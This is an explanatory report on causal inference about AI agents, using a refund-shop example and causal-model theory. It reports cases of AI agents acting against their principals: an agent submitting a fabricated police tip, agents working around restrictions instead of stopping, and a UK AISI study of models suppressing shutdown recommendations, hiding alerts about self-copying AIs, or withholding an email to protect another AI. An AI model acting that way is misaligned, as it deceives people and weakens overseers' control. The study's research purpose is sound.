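# Type-level and token-level causal inference about the behaviour of AI agents

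## Two questions about an agent's behaviour, and the models used to ask them

Causal inference is the study of how to tell which factors bring about an outcome and which merely accompany it. Its claims can be type-level, about kinds of cases ("smoking causes cancer"), or token-level, about one particular event ("this man's smoking caused his tumour"). Both matter for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, filling in forms or sending payments. We need type-level claims to predict how an agent will behave, and token-level claims to explain why it took a particular action.

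An incident from 2026 raises both kinds of question. On 18 July an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, adds that the agent's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but no such description appeared on the website. It gave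 no name or contact details, and Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September.

We can ask what makes agents of this kind do such things, or what made this agent send this tip on that evening. Anthropic answered the two questions separately. Its general answer is that most of the incidents it disclosed along with the tip are forms of what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". About the tip itself, Bot Mutiny quotes the company as writing that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", and that the company's view may change with further analysis.

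The general answer may not apply to the tip. In the published account, the model had no restriction to work around, since no rule barred it from submitting forms and the website accepted the text. Persistence may well explain most of the disclosed incidents and still have played no part in this one. The particular answer is rightly tentative. The gap in the instructions may have mattered, and so may the chance that brought the agent to that page, but a single run shows only what happened with both in place.

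### Types and tokens

Philosophers use "token" for a particular instance and "type" for the kind it belongs to, so a page with the word "refund" printed twice has two tokens of one type. Engineers also use "token" for the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This report calls those pieces "text tokens" and uses "token" alone for a particular event or case. Both levels have other common names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) lists "singular" and "actual" as synonyms for token causation, and "general" and "population-level" for type causation.

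A type-level causal claim can be true even if the effect rarely follows the cause. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) points out that "Drowsy driving causes crashes" does not mean that most drowsy drivers crash, just as mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus though most mosquitoes do not. Similarly, "threats of replacement raise the rate of sabotage" could be true of a model that sabotages its task in two out of a hundred runs with a threat and one out of a hundred without one.

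A causal claim can also be true at one level and false at the other. The same entry retells a case from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which someone reaching for cigarettes knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general. In Ellery Eells's opposite example, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one and so nobody has died of it. Eells concluded that neither level is more fundamental than the other. Others give one level priority. David Lewis and Daniel Hausman treat type-level claims as generalizations about token causes, while Hume and Mill held that a particular cause counts as one only because it falls under some regularity. An engineer can leave that dispute open, because the examples already show that establishing a claim at one level does not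 automatically establish its counterpart at the other.

People also use the two levels for different purposes. *Type and Token Causality*, an essay on causal reasoning in AI, associates type-level claims with prediction, and token-level claims with blame, explanation and the assessment of safety, which look back at past events. The essay's example is an agent that pushes a block through a space containing obstacles. Every obstacle is a potential cause of how the block moves, but an obstacle matters on a given occasion only if the block comes close enough, so a general list of causes is too long to explain one push. The Philadelphia case also involves both kinds of claim. When Anthropic changes its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, as Fortune reports, it relies on a type-level claim about training and behaviour. A police department that asks how this submission came about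 is asking for a token-level explanation.

### Agents, policies and runs

When introducing an earlier Claude model, Anthropic described agentic tasks as ones where the model "runs in a loop and uses tools". At each turn, the model receives everything so far: its instructions, messages, its own earlier reasoning and the results of its earlier actions. It then produces more text, some of which is a command to a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system. The tool's result goes back into the input, and the loop repeats.

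The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action given the information available to it. A run is one complete sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results, ending in an outcome. One policy can generate any number of runs, which can differ even when they start from the same input. The main reason is that the language model computes a probability for every text token it could write next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn text token then becomes part of the input for the next draw. If the agent writes "check" in one run and "refund" in another, it may call a different tool, get a different result and reach a different outcome.

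Operators can reduce this randomness by having the software always take the most probable text token, but some variation usually remains. Small differences in how the hardware rounds its arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable text tokens ranks first, and the world outside the agent (web pages, stock levels, other agents) changes between runs.

A policy can be described only by probabilities, while a run is a definite series of events. Type-level questions about an agent are mostly about its policy, and token-level questions are about a run.

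### A shop with two agents

A simpler case than the Philadelphia one will help with the rest. Suppose that an online shop lets two AI agents, A and B, handle its customers' complaints, and that either of them can issue a refund. The arrangement is realistic: Amazon Web Services announced new agents for customer service departments on 30 November 2026, and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes what they do in its title. Four letters describe what can happen on an order:

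- M is whether the customer's message contains a false claim, for instance that a parcel never arrived.
- A is whether agent A sends the refund command.
- B is whether agent B sends the refund command.
- R is whether the shop pays the refund.

Each takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. On one particular order, the message contains a false claim and both agents send the command. The payment system processes A's command first, pays the customer, and then discards B's command as a duplicate. So M, A, B and R all equal 1, and the shop has lost money. Which of these events caused the loss?

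### Variables and their values

M, A, B and R are variables. A variable is in effect a question with a fixed set of possible answers, called its values, exactly one of which is true in each case. "Whether agent A sends the command" is a variable, and "agent A sends the command" is one of its values.

It is easy to confuse the distinction between variables and values with the one between types and tokens, because causal graphs usually show variables in general and stories about blame usually mention particular values. They are separate distinctions. The entry on the metaphysics of causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy crosses them to get four sorts of causal claim. Its author notes that no standard vocabulary exists for the difference and proposes one, keeping "causation" for relations between definite happenings and "influence" for relations between variables. Applied to the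 shop, the scheme looks like this:

| | One particular case | Cases in general |
|---|---|---|
| Happenings (causation) | A's command caused the refund on this order. | False claims cause refunds. |
| Variables (influence) | Whether this message contained a false claim influenced whether A sent the command. | Whether a message contains a false claim influences whether agents send the command. |

Claims of influence carry less information than claims of causation. "How much novocaine a patient receives affects how much pain they will feel" is true, but nobody could learn from it alone that novocaine relieves pain. A claim of influence about a single case is still not a claim of causation. For example, whether agent A sends the command influences whether the shop pays, even on orders where A sent nothing and B did all the work.

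The choice of variables also matters, because the same event can be a value of several variables. The encyclopedia entry gives an example, adapted from Fred Dretske, in which Susan steals a bike from a shop that would have caught her whatever she stole. Her stealing the bike rather than buying it leads to her arrest, but her stealing the bike rather than the canoe does not. The question "Why did the agent submit a false homicide tip?" is ambiguous in the same way, so two investigators could answer it differently without disagreeing about any fact. If the variable is whether the agent submitted the form it had found, the gap in its instructions is an obvious candidate cause. If the variable is which form it submitted, one would look first at the random selection of webpages.

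Timing raises a similar problem, because R records whether the shop pays but not when. If B's command had been the only one, the customer would have got the same money a moment later. Whether that counts as the same outcome depends on how the modeller defines the variable.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which others. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The shop's graph has four arrows: M → A, M → B, A → R and B → R. There is no arrow from M to R because a message can move money only through an agent, and none between A and B because neither agent sees what the other does. Causal graphs normally contain no loops. A loop-free graph, together with probabilities for its variables, forms a causal Bayesian network if it meets the causal Markov condition, which concerns the statistical independence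 of variables given their direct causes.

Structural equations add how each variable depends on its direct causes. For the shop they are:

A := f_A(M, U_A)
B := f_B(M, U_B)
R := A ∨ B

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the reverse. The symbol "∨" means "or", so R equals 1 if at least one agent sends the command. The functions f_A and f_B represent the two agents' policies. U_A and U_B are exogenous terms, which means that no equation in the model explains their values. M is also exogenous, because the model has no equation for why customers lie. *Causal Bayes Nets and Token‑Causation* (Gebharter and Hüttemann 2023) calls terms like U_A error terms and uses them to represent systems that behave probabilistically. For an AI agent, they can stand for all the random draws of text tokens in a run and anything else that affects the agent but isn't in the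 model.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. To represent one, the modeller replaces the variable's own equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. Setting M to 1 is written do(M = 1). Suppose that each agent sends the command for half of the messages that contain a false claim and for a tenth of those that do not (these figures are invented), and that the two agents' random draws are independent. Under do(M = 1), the probability that neither agent sends it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the shop pays with probability 0.75. Under do(M = 0), the probability that neither sends it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the shop pays with probability 0.19. The difference, 0.56, is a type-level effect of false claims on refunds.

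Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose that half of all messages contain a false claim. Among the orders on which A happened to send no command, the shop paid on about 24 per cent. If the shop blocks A's commands on every order, it will pay on 30 per cent. The observed figure is lower because A is more often silent when a message is honest, and B also rarely refunds honest messages, whereas blocking A does not affect what customers write.

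An intervention must also leave the other equations unchanged. If both agents use the same refund tool, switching it off stops both of them, so it is not an intervention on A alone. With language models, the cleanest interventions are often edits to the text the model reads. When assessing several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the transcript of a run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

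A counterfactual states what would have happened in this same case had something been different. The modeller keeps the facts of the case, changes one variable by an intervention and recomputes only what lies downstream of it. In the order where both agents sent the command, M and B would still have been 1 had A not sent it, because neither depends on A. R would then have been 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the customer would still have received the refund. The same holds if B had not sent its command.

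Lewis excluded backtracking from judgements of causal dependence because it runs from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories explains. For example, A stays silent mostly when messages are honest, so one might argue that if A had been silent, the message would probably have been honest and B silent too. That reasoning would make A's command look like a cause of B's.

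What would have happened if the message had been honest depends on U_A and U_B, that is, on how the random draws fell in these two runs and on what the same draws would have produced from different text. The shop's order records do not contain that information, and we cannot infer it from the rates of 0.5 and 0.1.

The refund on this order would have happened without A's command, and it would also have happened without B's. Most people would still say that A's command caused it and B's did not, because the payment system carried out A's. The equation R := A ∨ B treats the two agents identically and leaves out the order of processing, which is what distinguishes them. For this sort of reason, Gebharter and Hüttemann regard causal graphs and structural equations as primarily type-level tools. A model that links smoking to lung cancer can predict how the cancer rate in a population will change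 if people smoke less, but it does not establish whether a particular smoker fell ill because of smoking. Applying the model to a particular case requires further assumptions, and different assumptions give different theories of actual causation.

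## What a general causal model says, and how one is measured for AI agents

A causal Bayesian network combines a loop-free causal graph (a directed acyclic graph) with a probability distribution over its variables. The causal Markov condition links the two by requiring every variable to be "probabilistically independent of its non-descendants conditional on its parents", in Gebharter and Hüttemann's formulation. A variable's parents are its direct causes in the graph, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

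Suppose one message in five at the refund shop contains a false claim (these figures are also invented). Agent A sends the refund command for 60 per cent of those messages and 10 per cent of honest ones. Agent B sends it for 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The agents' behaviour is correlated, since B acts on 34 per cent of the orders on which A acts but on only 14 per cent of the others. The Markov condition allows this correlation as long as it disappears once we know M. It does disappear here, because among orders with a false claim, B acts on half whether or not A does.

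The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* reports a proof by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleague Verma that the condition holds if the exogenous terms, here U_A and U_B, are independent of one another. Suppose instead that both agents ran on the same language model and its developer updated it one night. The update would affect both agents, and they would remain correlated even among orders with the same value of M. Adding the update to the graph would fix this. Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009) commits the modeller in general to including every variable that causes two or more others. The shop as described satisfies the condition, though philosophers dispute how many real systems do.

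For a graph without loops, the Markov condition is equivalent to a factorisation of the whole distribution. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the shop, with small letters for particular values:

P(m, a, b, r) = P(m) × P(a | m) × P(b | m) × P(r | a, b)

So the probability that a message contains a false claim, A acts, B does not and the shop pays is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.06. A full description of four yes-or-no variables would need 15 separate probabilities without the graph, but with it five are enough, plus the rule that the shop pays if either agent acts. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines a network as a graph with one probability rule for each variable and derives the joint distribution from those rules.

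The Markov condition requires independences but no dependences, so a graph with superfluous arrows can satisfy it. For example, adding an arrow from A to B in the shop's graph would not contradict any of the probabilities. The causal minimality condition excludes such arrows. A graph meets it if the graph satisfies the Markov condition but would stop satisfying it if we deleted any arrow or set of arrows. The arrow from A to B fails because B does not vary with A once we fix M. The arrow from A to R passes because A determines the refund when B does not act, and dependence in one circumstance is enough. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that minimality is more than a preference for simple graphs. With a proviso, they derive it from the interventionist account of causation, on which a cause is something one could manipulate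 to change its effect.

### Seeing that an agent is silent and forcing it to be

So far, the arrows need not point from cause to effect. If we reverse the arrow from M to A, so that A's command influences whether the message contains a false claim, the new graph fits the shop's order records exactly as well as the original. Pearl explains that we can't distinguish two graphs by observation if they connect the same pairs of variables and if arrows from two unconnected variables meet in the same places. Reversing this arrow changes neither. We reject the reversed graph because we know, from something other than the probabilities, that the message arrives before the agent reads it.

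A network counts as causal only if it is also right about interventions. Pearl's definition considers every distribution that would result from setting any of the variables to any values, and it imposes three requirements:

- Each of these distributions satisfies the Markov condition with the same graph.
- A variable that someone sets to a value has that value with probability 1.
- Every other variable keeps the probabilities, given its parents, that it had before the intervention.

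Together these yield the truncated factorisation, which gives the effect of any intervention. One takes the ordinary product, deletes the factors for the variables one has set, and keeps the rest:

P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables Vᵢ outside X

Here paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents, and the formula covers the combinations v that agree with X = x. Statisticians also know it as the g-formula or the manipulated density, two names that *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) traces to separate lines of work. If the shop forces A to be inactive, the factor P(a | m) goes:

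P(m, b, r | do(A = 0)) = P(m) × P(b | m) × P(r | A = 0, b)

With this formula we can trace exactly where the gap between seeing A silent and blocking it comes from. The table follows 1,000 orders.

| Message | Orders | A silent of its own accord | B refunds among those | B refunds if the shop blocks A on all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 200 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 800 | 720 | 72 | 80 |
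| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 112 | 180 |

When A is silent of its own accord, the shop pays on 112 orders out of 800, so P(R = 1 | A = 0) = 0.14. When the shop blocks A, it pays on 180 out of 1,000, so P(R = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.18. Both figures are averages of B's two refund rates, and they differ only in the weight on false claims:

- Seeing: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14
- Forcing: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

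The probability of a false claim is 0.2 across all orders and 0.1 among those on which A is silent. Blocking A leaves the probability at 0.2 because the orders then include the 200 on which A would have acted. Of those 200, 120 contain a false claim, and B refunds 68. A manager who relied on the observed figure would expect blocking A to reduce refunds from 312 per thousand orders to 140, but they would fall only to 180.

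The graph with the reversed arrow gives a different result. In this graph, the factor that links M to A is P(m | a), which belongs to M and so remains after the deletion. Blocking A would therefore make customers more honest, and the shop would pay on 14 per cent of orders. Two networks can thus imply the same frequencies for everything in the shop's records but different gains from blocking an agent.

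### Changing one mechanism at a time

The truncated factorisation relies on what Pearl calls autonomy, meaning that changing one variable's equation leaves the others unchanged. If that holds, the shop can predict the results of changes it has never tried. Suppose it plans to retrain A to refund 20 per cent of false claims instead of 60. Replacing that one number gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.272, so refunds would fall from 31.2 to 27.2 per cent of orders. The records alone could not have supported this prediction, because they all predate the change.

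Autonomy can fail, for example if customers learn that A has become stricter and write different messages. Pearl mentions a similar problem in economics, where consumers hoard goods when a government fixes prices, and recommends modelling the reaction explicitly. Autonomy can also fail between the agents themselves. If A and B are two copies of one language model, retraining the model changes both.

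A causal network can correctly predict the effects of every intervention and still not determine what would have happened in an individual case. Pearl illustrates this with a clinical trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. Joe, one of the treated patients, died. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, in which case Joe would have died anyway. Or half the patients may be people who would die if treated and live if not, and the other half the reverse, in which case Joe would have lived without the treatment. Both possibilities produce the same death rates in a trial of any size, and the same network, with no arrow between treatment and death.

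The same could be true of an agent. An instruction that leaves the overall rate of some behaviour unchanged could, in principle, change the outcome of every run, by causing the behaviour in some runs and preventing it in as many others. This is an extreme case, and nobody has reason to think real instructions work so neatly. But a network contains only the probability of each outcome given its causes, not how a particular patient or run would have turned out under the alternative.

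### An experiment with twelve factors

Researchers have to estimate the probabilities for a real agent. Records of ordinary use are a poor source because whatever led an operator to write a certain instruction may also affect how the agent behaves. A's silence was a poor guide to the effect of blocking A for the same reason. An experimenter can remove this problem by assigning a factor's value at random. The factor then has no parents in the graph, so observing it at some value is equivalent to setting it to that value.

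The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, applied this method on a large scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers placed language models in simulated workplaces and measured how often the models took unsanctioned actions, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests that a model's values differ from those of humans, and much of the behaviour they observed has other plausible explanations.

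The researchers built 11 environments from six basic scenarios. In one, an assistant ranks Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a spam filter can misfile a security alert about an AI. A security analyst can fail to escalate an incident in which an AI tries to copy itself out of its owner's control, and a reviewer can recommend deploying an AI system even though transcripts show it cheated on its tests. The researchers varied 12 factors within these environments. They call six of the factors strategic because those six affect whether an unsanctioned action would serve an agent pursuing its own goals.

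| Factor | What varies |
|---|---|
| **Strategic** | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the instructions give the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' aims conflict with the AI's |
| Threat to AI | Whether the AI faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Action oversight | Whether a human will apparently review its actions |
| Action efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose |
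| Reasoning privacy | Whether humans can supposedly read its reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether instructions discourage actions that humans would not want |
| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult humans |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task |
| Filler richness | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | When the scenario takes place |
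| Reasoning tag | The label under which the AI writes its reasoning |

For every run, software drew a value for each factor independently of the others, with some values more likely than others. A goal conflict was present in 75 per cent of runs and a threat of replacement in 50 per cent. Some factors did not fit every scenario; threats, for example, varied in only four of the six. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newer models have since overtaken the most capable of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the relevant behaviour and classed 132,669 runs, or 21 per cent, as unsanctioned.

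The researchers were less interested in that overall rate than in how it changed across settings. Suppose a model resists being shut down in some test. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the test's designers may have found a prompt that could make the model do almost anything. The rate of resistance doesn't show which explanation is right. Varying the threat, while also varying everything else independently of it, gives some evidence.

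### Reading an odds ratio

Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the runs with a logistic regression, which gives the probability of an unsanctioned action as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value. The contributions add up inside the exponential, so each factor multiplies the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). Doubling the odds (an odds ratio of 2) raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2, 33 per cent to 50, and 96 per cent to 98. The researchers prefer this scale because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change than one from 50 to 54, although both add four percentage points.

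*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's own summary for a general audience, reports odds ratios of around 1.5 for goal instructions and goal conflicts, and describes this as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That is accurate for rare behaviour, since an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, but it would raise a rate of 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

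As a causal model, the regression has an arrow directly from each factor to one outcome, and it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever values the others take. The refund shop would violate that assumption badly, since A's command matters only when B sends none. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for a few such interactions, for example whether efficacy matters more when the AI has a goal, but found nothing significant and did not pursue the question.

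### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically took no unsanctioned actions. The researchers had to rework the scenarios until some appeared, which exposed them to circular analysis, or using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on how fast a group of neurons fires. When researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment, they find that the quiet ones sped up and the busy ones slowed down. This can happen even without treatment, because a neuron that is unusually quiet in one measurement tends to be closer to its average in the next.

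Järviniemi and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI. A researcher writes a scenario in which a company plans to discontinue the model, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps revising the text until the model misbehaves. The researcher then deletes the threat of discontinuation, and the model misbehaves less often. This is weaker evidence of self-preservation than it seems, because the revisions had selected a text that produced misbehaviour in combination with the threat, and almost any change to a text tuned this way would probably reduce the rate.

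To avoid this, they tested each revision on randomly drawn combinations of the factors and aimed to raise the average rate across all of them. A revision that suited only the version with a threat would have raised that average very little. They also chose at random which models to test the revisions on, so that the scenarios would not be tailored to one model, and they registered their research questions in advance. However, goal conflicts were present in three quarters of the draws, so the revisions were more likely to be tailored to scenarios with a conflict, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers acknowledge this bias but doubt that it is a major limitation. They also point out that their precautions do not make the scenarios typical of ordinary use.

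### What changed the agents' behaviour

The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions not to act against human wishes, and instructions about acting independently. To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much better the regression predicted the outcomes when it included each group. Call the improvement S for the strategic factors alone, N for the non-strategic factors alone and T for all twelve. The strategic share is then

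(S − N + T) / 2T

This share is the average of what the strategic factors add when they come first (S) and what they add when they come after the other factors (T − N), divided by T. If S were 60, N 50 and T 100, the share would be 55 per cent. The actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30 and 70 per cent. Six of the 23 models had too little evidence to include.

That figure is a share of what the regression explained, not of the behaviour itself, and UK AISI concedes that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. It is mainly useful for ruling out two extreme views, that strategic considerations have no influence on these models and that they are the only influence.

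The individual factors are more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairings of a model with an environment. Where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, so the claim that threats of replacement raise the rate of sabotage generalises less well than the corresponding claim about goal conflicts. Action efficacy had little effect. An agent that cared about consequences should misbehave less when misbehaviour would achieve nothing, so this is some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But the texts conveyed efficacy more subtly than threats or conflicts, and the models may have missed it.

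The researchers found no clear trend in the overall strategic share as models became more capable. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on one environment. In it, a user asks an assistant to email a colleague and oppose a purchase of AI chips, and the assistant counts as acting without authorization if it doesn't send the email. The recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first, which is fairly benign. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the behaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The trend is therefore better evidence that capable models hesitate over contentious requests than that they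 are increasingly willing to work against people.

### From pooled effects to a single run

Because the factors varied at random, the pooled effects support causal claims. Adding a goal conflict made unsanctioned actions more frequent on average within these environments. It is less certain that it would do so elsewhere, because the researchers had tuned the scenarios to produce misbehaviour and some models suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 said it believed or suspected it was in a test in 30 per cent of the runs that the researchers checked for this.

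It is harder still to say why the effects occur. UK AISI suggests that the results support reading earlier isolated cases of misbehaviour as partly indicative of "genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious and states that the work gives no direct evidence on such deeper questions. This caution seems right, because the study did not distinguish between two possibilities. A goal conflict might make an agent pursue its own goal, or it might only draw the agent's attention to an option it would otherwise have overlooked.

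UK AISI's study measured how rates of action respond to changes, although UK AISI introduces the method as a way to understand "why an AI takes a particular action". An average effect can conceal opposite effects in different models. Additional filler material raised the rate of unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. Results differ just as much between environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 3,180 of 3,590 runs of one version of an email scenario, but in only 1 of 2,944 runs of two other versions. An odds ratio pooled across models and environments therefore may not describe the effect in any single model or environment.

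Because the policy is random, knowing the model, the environment and every factor would not determine the outcome. To estimate how much of the variation in outcomes any function of the settings could predict, Järviniemi and colleagues took a selection of models and environments and repeated a sample of configurations until each had 30 runs. They treated the rest of the variation as irreducible. On average, a regression that included extra details of each environment captured only about half of the predictable part, and the standard 12 factors often captured much less.

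In one published transcript from the chip-purchase environment, the user wanted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to raise ethical objections to the chosen supplier. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned an instruction to put practical outcomes before abstract principles, which the request seemed to contradict, and another that encouraged it to work independently. It also noted that changing supplier would lead the company to drop Beam, an AI assistant "like me, apparently", that the company's leadership had already approved the purchase, and that the timing of the user's objections was suspicious. The agent did not comply, and the judge classed the run as unsanctioned. A goal instruction, a goal conflict, an instruction to act independently and a threat to an AI were all present, alongside details that the 12 factors do not cover. The regression's coefficients would be practically the same whichever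 of these led the agent to hold the email back, so they would be little help to someone investigating this run.

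## How a general model abstracts from particular cases

A general causal model leaves out almost everything about the cases it covers. The chip-purchase transcript contains instructions, a user's objections and the agent's reasoning, but the regression reduces all this to twelve factor values and one outcome. Gebharter and Hüttemann examine how much a modeller can discard and still have a causal Bayesian network. Working in the opposite direction from an experimenter, they suppose that we already know what caused what in every particular case, and ask which type-level graph those facts support.

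### Building a graph from particular causes

A general model starts with a set of variables and covers every system they could describe. A system is one concrete situation, such as a single order at the refund shop. With background conditions held fixed, these systems include every such situation that the laws of nature allow, whether or not it ever happens. The model requires that causes not run in circles, so if a value of X causes a value of Y in one system, the reverse never happens in another. It must also be possible to disrupt any causal connection, so a cause that produces its effect in one system fails to do so in some other.

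Step 1 identifies causes. X is a type-level cause of Y if at least one value of X causes at least one value of Y in at least one system, even if that case is unusual.

Step 2 separates direct causes from indirect ones. A set of variables screens Y off from X if, once we know the values in the set, learning X does not change the probability of Y. The direct causes of Y are the smallest set of its type-level causes that screens Y off from the rest. Probabilities here are frequencies, so the probability of Y given certain values is the share of all systems with those values in which Y occurs.

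In Gebharter and Hüttemann's example, a general might order a hitman to blow up a facility, and a backup is supposed to detonate the bomb if the hitman fails.

| Variable | Type-level causes (step 1) | Direct causes (step 2) |
|---|---|---|
| General gives the order | None | None |
| Hitman presses the button | General | General |
| Backup presses the button | General, hitman | General, hitman |
| Bomb detonates | General, hitman, backup | Hitman, backup |
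| Facility is destroyed | General, hitman, backup, bomb | Bomb |

Step 1 produces ten arrows, and step 2 keeps six. The general is not a direct cause of the detonation because the order makes no difference once we know who pressed the button. The backup's action depends directly on both the general and the hitman. Even when the hitman has pressed the button, the backup may wrongly believe that the hitman failed, and is more likely to press it too if the general gave the order.

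Applying the same procedure to the refund shop reproduces its existing graph. A false claim causes a refund on some orders, so step 1 draws an arrow from M to R. Step 2 removes that arrow because the two agents' commands together screen the refund off from the message.

### Three conditions

The construction works only under three conditions, and Gebharter and Hüttemann accept that facts about particular causes cannot justify those conditions. Particular causes alone therefore do not determine a causal Bayesian network.

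The first condition is ordering uniqueness, which means that only one smallest screening-off set exists. Suppose the shop had only agent A, which refunded every false claim and no honest one. M, A and R would then always have the same value. The message would screen the refund off from the agent, and the agent would screen the refund off from the message, so step 2 could not establish which is the direct cause. Some randomness in the agent's behaviour would help, because if A occasionally departed from its rule, the refund would follow A rather than M.

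The second condition, Markov distribution, requires the values to be spread across the systems so that the finished graph satisfies the whole causal Markov condition. Step 2 ensures only that a variable's direct causes screen it off from its indirect ones, not that a common cause screens its effects off from each other. The condition would fail at the shop if the graph omitted an overnight update to a language model that both agents share.

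The third condition, difference-making, requires causal connections in particular systems to show up as statistical dependence in at least some circumstances. Pearl's clinical trial would violate this condition if the treatment killed as many patients as it saved. The treatment would be a cause of death in step 1, but it would be left out in step 2 because the death rate would be the same with and without it.

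### Theories that disagree about causes but agree about graphs

Step 1 assumes we know what caused what in each system, but philosophers disagree about what makes something a cause. Gebharter and Hüttemann compare three theories. On Lewis's simple counterfactual theory, an effect depends on its cause, either directly or through a chain of dependences. On the process theory, an unbroken physical process that carries energy or momentum must connect cause and effect. On Hüttemann's own disruption theory, a cause typically makes a system behave differently than it would have if undisturbed.

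Gebharter and Hüttemann test these theories on a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy flies a bomber towards a target with Billy as her escort. An enemy pilot, called Enemy, arrives to shoot her down, but Billy shoots Enemy down first and Suzy destroys the target. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. They also consider a version without Billy, in which Enemy shoots Suzy's plane and the target survives. The table lists some of the claims on which the theories disagree.

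| Claim | Counterfactual | Process | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With Billy** | | | |
| Enemy's being on a mission caused Enemy not to fire | No | Yes | No |
| Enemy's not firing caused Suzy to pull her trigger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Billy's being on his mission caused Suzy to pull her trigger | Yes | No | No |
| Billy's being on his mission caused the target's destruction | Yes | No | Yes |
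| **Without Billy** | | | |
| Suzy's being on her mission caused her not to pull her trigger | No | Yes | No |
| Enemy's firing caused the target's survival | Yes | No | Yes |

Many of these disagreements do not affect the graph. For example, the theories disagree over whether Enemy's not firing caused Suzy to pull her trigger, but they agree that in Billy's absence Enemy's firing caused her not to pull it. Step 1 needs only one instance, so all three theories yield an arrow from Enemy's trigger to Suzy's. Gebharter and Hüttemann conclude that the type-level graph is robust, meaning that it is largely the same whichever theory of particular causes is right.

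The process theory doesn't connect Billy or Enemy to the target in either version, because no physical process runs from them to it. Only the counterfactual theory connects Billy to Suzy's trigger. Gebharter and Hüttemann's graph for the mission therefore distinguishes arrows that all three theories yield from arrows that only some yield.

How much this matters depends on step 2. If the target's chances of survival depend only on whether Suzy pulls her trigger, then her trigger screens the target off from Billy and Enemy, and the graph doesn't need the disputed arrows to the target. But suppose Enemy sometimes fires just as Suzy releases her bomb and spoils her aim. Then whether the target survives depends on Enemy's trigger even when we know that Suzy pulled hers. The counterfactual theory includes an arrow for this dependence, and a process theory that left it out would produce a graph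 that violates the Markov condition.

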